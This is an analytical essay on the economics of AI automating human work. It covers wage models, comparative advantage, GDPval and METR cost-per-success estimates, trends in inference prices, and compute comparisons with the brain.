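In a more realistic version of the model, machines take over different kinds of jobs gradually. Each job makes the others more valuable, so people who do the remaining jobs earn more. Wages can rise this way for a long time before they fall. The shift to machines may be quick when it comes. Suppose jobs are ranked by people's advantage over machines, and that advantage is three times as great three-quarters of the way up the ranking as it is a quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows 22% a year, machines could go from doing a quarter of all kinds of jobs to three-quarters in four years.

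As the one exception, Hanson allowed that some customers may insist on being served by a human, perhaps for the status it gives them. If such work keeps labour's exponent at 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of 18, and wages rise along with output.

The model has no scarcity price, because Hanson assumed that anyone could produce as many machines as they wanted, instantly, at the current price. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's argument about wafers and power stations casts doubt on this assumption. If factories can't keep up, the rent on a machine stays above the level given by Hanson's formula, and wages fall and output grows more slowly. His conclusions therefore describe the eventual level of wages better than the speed at which they reach it.

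### Comparative advantage

Restrepo's 2025 model also ties wages to what computing could earn elsewhere. Restrepo expects machines to take over all the work that would otherwise hold back growth. People may keep some of the other work, but labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

Economists often reply to such predictions with the principle of comparative advantage, which says that people can find work even if machines are better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can do research worth $200 or bookkeeping worth $40, while a person can do bookkeeping worth $20. If a firm moves the machine from research to bookkeeping, it gives up $200 of research to get $40 of bookkeeping, so it does better to leave the machine in research and employ the person as a bookkeeper.

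Scarce chips protect a bookkeeper's pay, and every new factory reduces that protection. Suppose factories make so many machines that the best other use of one earns only $10 an hour. A machine can do two hours of a person's bookkeeping in one, so the firm pays $5 to replace an hour of the bookkeeper's time and won't pay the bookkeeper more than that. Comparative advantage means there is a wage at which the bookkeeper gets the job, but it doesn't keep that wage above the cost of food and housing.

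Wages could hold up better if people have to check what machines do, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues they must. If each hour of a machine's work takes fifteen minutes to check, one person can oversee four machines. If each machine produces $37 of output an hour and rents for $5, the four together produce $128 an hour more than they cost, and employers would bid the checker's wage up towards that sum. The wage would fall again as the extra output became less valuable, or as soon as machines could do the checking.

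## What AI work costs beside human work in 2025 and 2026

Moravec, Grace and the pessimists had to estimate the cost of having a machine do a professional's work, because no machine could do it yet. By 2025 companies were selling models that could do some of that work at published prices, and researchers began giving the same tasks to people and machines. A machine's attempt usually cost far less than a person's. An employer's savings depended on how often the machine's attempts failed and how long it took someone to discover the failures.

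### Tokens, tasks and successes

AI companies usually charge for each token a model reads or writes, so the cost of a task depends on the number of tokens as well as their price. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026) compares three ways of matching classical texts with their translations. The simplest sent a model a single request. Using an agent, a system in which a model works through a task in steps, cost 1.8 times as much at list prices, and a workflow that also audited the agent's output cost 5.2 times as much. Most of the 75 million tokens the agent sent were repeats, and a discount for repeated text cut its bill from about $8.30 to $2.03.

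The price of an attempt can mislead too, because the buyer also pays for the failures. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, describes calculating the cost per success by dividing the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. An attempt that costs $2 and works half the time costs $4 per success. If it works once in a hundred times, each success costs $200, and if it never works, no amount of money buys a success. The calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first and that recognising a success costs nothing.

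*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compares the prices of people and agents on the same tasks. Human workers charged $24.79 a task on average, while agents cost $0.94 running on GPT-4o and $2.39 running on Claude Sonnet 4. By METR's measure, even the more expensive agent would cost less than a human if one attempt in ten succeeded. But the comparison leaves out the cost of checking the agents' work, which may still be necessary, according to the paper.

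### Nearly seven hours of work for 76 cents

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI estimated what checking costs. They asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own work. On a set of 220 tasks, a professional took an average of 404 minutes per task, which cost $361 at the median wage for each occupation. Other experts then compared the professional's work with a model's without knowing which was which.

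OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about 76 cents a task, 474 times less than the professional. That is 11 cents per human-equivalent hour, compared with $54 for the professional. But experts judged GPT-5's work better than the professional's 39% of the time, and an expert needed 109 minutes to assess it, which was worth $86.

Suppose a professional asks GPT-5 once, checks the result, and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected cost is

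M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the cost of the model's attempt, R the cost of checking it, w the chance that it is good enough, and H the cost of the professional's doing the whole task. For GPT-5 this gives

$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 = $307.

The professional saves 15%. If each new attempt had the same 39% chance of being good enough, someone who kept asking until one succeeded would spend (M + R) / w on average, or about $222.

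Patwardhan and colleagues made the same calculation for three older models. The table shows how many times cheaper each method is than the unaided professional, so a figure below 1 means the method costs more.

| Model | Win rate | Model's cost alone | One try, then redo | Keep trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
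| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o was by far the cheapest model to run, but it was the only one that cost its user more than it saved. Trying a model first saves money only if the cost of running it and checking its work (M + R) is less than its win rate times the cost of human work (w × H). On these tasks, the model therefore has to win at least 24% of the time. The price of computing has little effect on the total. If GPT-5 were free, the $307 would fall to $306, whereas halving the time spent on checking would save $43.

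The $307 is probably too high for an employer who would accept adequate work, because it includes the cost of having the professional redo every task on which the model did not win. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing entries, they rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. They considered most of the rest usable, and in 23% of cases they preferred GPT-5's version. If the professional redid only the bad ones, at most 18% of tasks would need redoing, and the cost would fall to about $151. Working unaided would cost about 2.4 times as much.

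Rare catastrophic mistakes could cancel the saving. The experts rated about 3% of the losing entries catastrophic, which includes giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. If the person checking missed one catastrophe in ten, and each missed one cost $30,000, the losses would use up the whole $54 that GPT-5 saves on an average task. A hospital could face a mistake that expensive, though a translation agency might never do so.

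GDPval also makes the work easier than it is in most jobs. Each request explains what to produce and comes with the necessary files, and when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse. Their estimate of the human cost is probably too low, though, because it leaves out the time a supervisor often spends checking the professional's work and uses median wages, which probably understate what such experienced people earn. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses the same 220 tasks but counts more of the time a person spends working with AI, including setup, writing prompts, monitoring, correcting and waiting for output.

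### Why longer tasks cost more per hour

What an agent costs per hour of human work it replaces also depends on how long the task is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates agents by their time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used one of METR's charts to work out what agents cost for each hour of work by a software engineer, who cost $120 an hour.

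At their cheapest, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 for each hour the same work would take an engineer. They cost far more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take an engineer 45 minutes, and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, the longest it could manage. Half the attempts at that length fail, so if an engineer could simply try again after each failure, o3 would cost $700 for every hour of the engineer's work it replaced.

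Ord doubted the OpenAI figures because METR seemed to have estimated them from the price of an older model. He thought the true costs might be several times lower. His evidence that agents get more expensive as tasks get longer is stronger than his evidence that they had already become more expensive than engineers.

An earlier paper of his, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), offers one reason for the rise. If an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. *Agent economics*, a forum post that applies this idea to costs, gives the example of an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks, about a quarter of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

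A person costs H per hour however long the task is. If an agent costs c per hour, checking costs r per hour, and the agent starts again after each failure, then the agent is cheaper on tasks of up to

T × log2(H / (c + r)) hours

where T is the length of task it completes half the time. The table takes an engineer at $120 an hour and an agent with a two-hour half-life. In the last column, checking costs 24% of the engineer's time, the same share as in GDPval.

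| Agent's cost per hour | Longest worthwhile task, free checking | Longest worthwhile task, paid checking |
|---|---|---|
| $12 | 6.6 hours | 3.1 hours |
| $1.20 | 13.3 hours | 4.0 hours |
| nothing | no limit | 4.1 hours |

With paid checking, a tenfold fall in the price of computing adds less than an hour, while doubling the half-life to four hours would double every figure in the table. *Agent economics* concludes that the half-life is the only number that matters much, which is about right when somebody has to pay for checking. The model is unfavorable to agents in one way, because it assumes that all their work is thrown away after a failure, when in practice an engineer could often repair it.

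METR has tested how far an agent's advantage extends on one real research problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. *Expenditure Horizon* (METR, 2026) estimates, from interviews with two frequent contributors, that cutting the time by a further 1% took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then gave six AI models the record from March 2026, about 86 seconds, and let each try to improve it.

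The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise when METR reran their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. METR estimated that the agents lost their advantage over people at budgets between $0 and about $3,000, depending on the model. Since $3,000 would pay for about 20 hours of an engineer's work, money beyond that bought more progress from people than from even the best agent.

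The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, while the $2,500 counts only human labour. METR also thought its set-up was inefficient, but it did not expect a cheaper one to change the result much, because the agents ran out of ideas. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the human contributors spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, but the $2,500 already includes those hours.

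A long project can also take a lot of a researcher's time even when an agent does the work. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that ran a study of neural-network designs for about ten weeks. It used about 2,400 hours of graphics-chip time, and a researcher spent one to two hours a day watching for breakdowns during the active phases. If those phases covered every working day, the researcher spent 50 to 100 hours, which would cost $7,500 to $15,000 at METR's rate of $150 an hour. Renting the chips at $2.35 an hour, the price of an H100 in March 2026, would have cost about $5,600. The paper does not claim that the agent was cheaper than a researcher.

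### Whether AI work is getting cheaper

Researchers disagree about how fast these costs are changing, partly because they hold different things constant. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate the cost of running models on three standard tests. For models with the best combinations of price and score, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. The results for science and mathematics questions are fairly solid, but there were only 13 data points for programming, too few to rule out the possibility that the cost stayed the same or rose.

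Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model had the highest score rose 3- to 18-fold each year. The best models were larger and wrote much longer chains of reasoning before answering. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on the same two trends, notes that reasoning models do better on many tasks when users spend more running them. In an extreme case from Gundlach and colleagues' paper, OpenAI's o3 at its highest setting cost about $3,000 per puzzle on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. The same sum would pay for 25 hours of work by Ord's software engineer.

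Both trends can hold at once because the best models keep moving on to harder tasks. Suppose the cost of a given task falls fivefold a year, and each year the best models manage a new task that takes 15 times as much computing as the last.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | $1 | $0.20 | $0.04 |
| Harder task | impossible | $3 | $0.60 |
| Hardest task | impossible | impossible | $9 |

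Every task gets cheaper for AI each year, but the cost of the hardest task that any model can do triples. Whether AI becomes more expensive relative to people depends on how long these hardest tasks take a person. If they take three times as long each year, the ratio stays the same. METR found that the time horizon of the best agents doubled every seven months up to 2025, or grew 3.3-fold a year. The best agents' cost per hour of human work would therefore have held roughly steady at the bottom of Gundlach and colleagues' range for cost growth, and risen more than fivefold a year at the top. This comparison is rough because their data came from tests and METR's came from programming tasks.

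Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *AgentTime* (2026) tested three of that year's leading agents on the same 666 runs. At list prices, the runs cost about $3,000 with OpenAI's Sol, $9,000 with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and $12,000 with OpenAI's newer Astra.

Other studies of fixed performance broadly agree with Gundlach and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Total cost can also fall because models use fewer tokens. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a model needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to answer 27% of the questions on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. By December, a newer model needed only 5 million. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold,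 a rate of about fivefold a year.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token of a model of constant ability fell about 40% a year (margin of error 10% to 59%), so a dollar bought about 1.7 times as many tokens each year as the year before. Half of the decline came in two months of 2025, when cheap and capable new models went on sale, and the price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu's figure is lower mainly because it covers the whole range of models on offer, while Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cheapest ways to get each score.

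Zhu's data do not show how the price of a completed task, the figure buyers most need, is changing. The estimated price rises 36% a year if the calculation starts in April 2025, rises 120% a year if it starts in September 2025, and falls 38% a year if it starts in March 2026. The margin of error on each estimate is wide enough to include no change. Zhu also had to assume that each model had always used as many tokens per task as it did in the summer of 2026. The paper's first version reported a result for completed tasks, but the November 2026 revision withdrew it.

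Zhu also cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI that the cost of completing tasks to a given standard has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. This estimate doesn't conflict with Zhu's result, because Zhu had figures for only 14 of the 87 models that gave Emberson and Roodman the lowest costs.

For somebody with a particular task, the estimates of faster price declines are the better guide, since a buyer can switch to the cheapest model that is good enough. If o3 really cost $350 an hour on its longest tasks, a fivefold fall each year would bring that down to the engineer's $120 in about eight months, while Zhu's rate would take about two years. Neither rate applies to the cost of checking the model's work, which was most of what GPT-5's user spent before redoing any of it. On GDPval's tasks, an employer gained far more from the rise in win rates between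 GPT-4o and GPT-5 than from any fall in prices.

### How much computing the work took

We can also use these prices to test the earlier estimates of how much computing a human-level machine needs. A company that isn't selling at a loss can't spend more on computing than it charges, so the price of a task puts an upper limit on how much computing went into it.

A GB300 costs $2.60 an hour to own and power, so GPT-5's 76 cents per task buys about 18 minutes on one. In that time the chip does about 10^18 FLOP. Spread over the 404 minutes a professional needs, that is about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, close to Grace's conversion of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Dividing by the 39% win rate raises it to about 10^14 FLOP/s per success. If GPT-5 ran on four-bit numbers, it could have done about six times as much arithmetic for the same money, or nearly 7 × 10^14 FLOP/s per success.

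| | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Moravec's estimate for the brain | 3 × 10^13 |
| Byrnes's upper bound | 10^14 |
| GPT-5 per successful task, from its price | 10^14 to 7 × 10^14 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^15 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, low | 10^20 |

OpenAI may have charged less than its costs, but even if it charged only a tenth of its costs, GPT-5 would have used less than 10^16 FLOP/s, a ten-thousandth of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's lower figure. The agents of 2026 use more, but still far less than that figure. The experiments in *AgentTime* ran for about 1,700 hours and used at most $86,000 of model time at list prices, or about $51 an hour. That buys 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s on a GB300, or about 10^17 with four-bit numbers.

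A machine does not need 10^20 FLOP/s to do several hours of skilled desk work, at least when the instructions are clear. The brain may still do the equivalent of 10^20 FLOP/s, with GPT-5 reaching the same result using less computation. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the brain estimate to calculate what a machine would cost, and for this kind of work it overstated the cost by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

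### What the prices don't cover

The low prices apply only to work the models can do. GDPval leaves out physical labour, conversation with colleagues or clients, and jobs that depend on knowledge nobody has written down. On the tasks it includes, GPT-5's win rate was highest on those that take a person less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. Ord notes that AI systems also still struggled with some spatial reasoning and everyday physics tasks that people find quick and simple.

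The cost of the tasks a model can do is of little help in predicting the cost of a task it can't yet do at any price. Nobody could tell from Deep Blue's success at chess how much computing a robot housekeeper would need. Models may have first learned the tasks that suit them best, and the rest of human work may need far more computing.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders can therefore still be right about AGI as they defined it, since their machine has to do nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour. But they now need to explain why the remaining work should take at least 100,000 times as much computing as writing a legal brief or building a financial model. Work with a longer time horizon might well need ten or a hundred times as much. At GPT-5's prices, a hundredfold increase would raise the model's cost to $11 per human-equivalent hour, or about $29 per success before checking, slightly above their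 target.

### Whether cheap hardware was enough

The same figures can be used to test Moravec's view. At Grace's 2015 price, the 10^18 FLOP in one of GPT-5's attempts would have cost about $29, or $180 on the higher estimate of its computing. A professional charged $361 in GDPval. If GPT-5 had existed in 2015, running it would have cost less than paying the professional, provided that computers then had enough memory. If prices fell tenfold every four years, the lower figure would have matched the professional's price in about 2011, fourteen years before anyone had such a program.

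Hardware explains part of the delay, because somebody had to train the model before anyone could run it. The largest training run of 2025 cost about $170 million, if the trend in Longterm Wiki's summary held. Computing cost about 40 times as much in 2015 as in 2023, so the same run would have cost roughly $7 billion at 2015 prices, far more than anyone was then spending on AI. Nobody in 2015 knew how to do such a run, either. Moravec's method is a poor way to estimate when a program would exist, though it gives a fair estimate of when a finished one would be cheap to run.

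Gundlach and colleagues' figures also suggest that cheaper hardware now lowers costs less than better software does. On the science questions, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year. They attribute a factor of about 1.4 to cheaper hardware, 3.2 to better algorithms and the remaining 1.2 to competition between companies. Because these factors multiply, hardware accounts for about a fifth of the fall on a logarithmic scale. The split is approximate, because they estimated the effect of algorithms from models that anyone can download and run, and assumed that competition had already cut the profit on those to almost nothing.

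GDPval gives the most support to people who deny that hardware prices decide when human-level AI arrives, because free computing would have saved GPT-5's user less than a dollar. Their view fits less well with results at the limit of what agents can do. Most of the budgets for METR's agents went to computing for experiments, and o3's longest tasks may have cost more than an engineer would. Cheaper chips would lower both costs, although the agents in METR's trial seemed to stop producing useful ideas before computing became the main obstacle.
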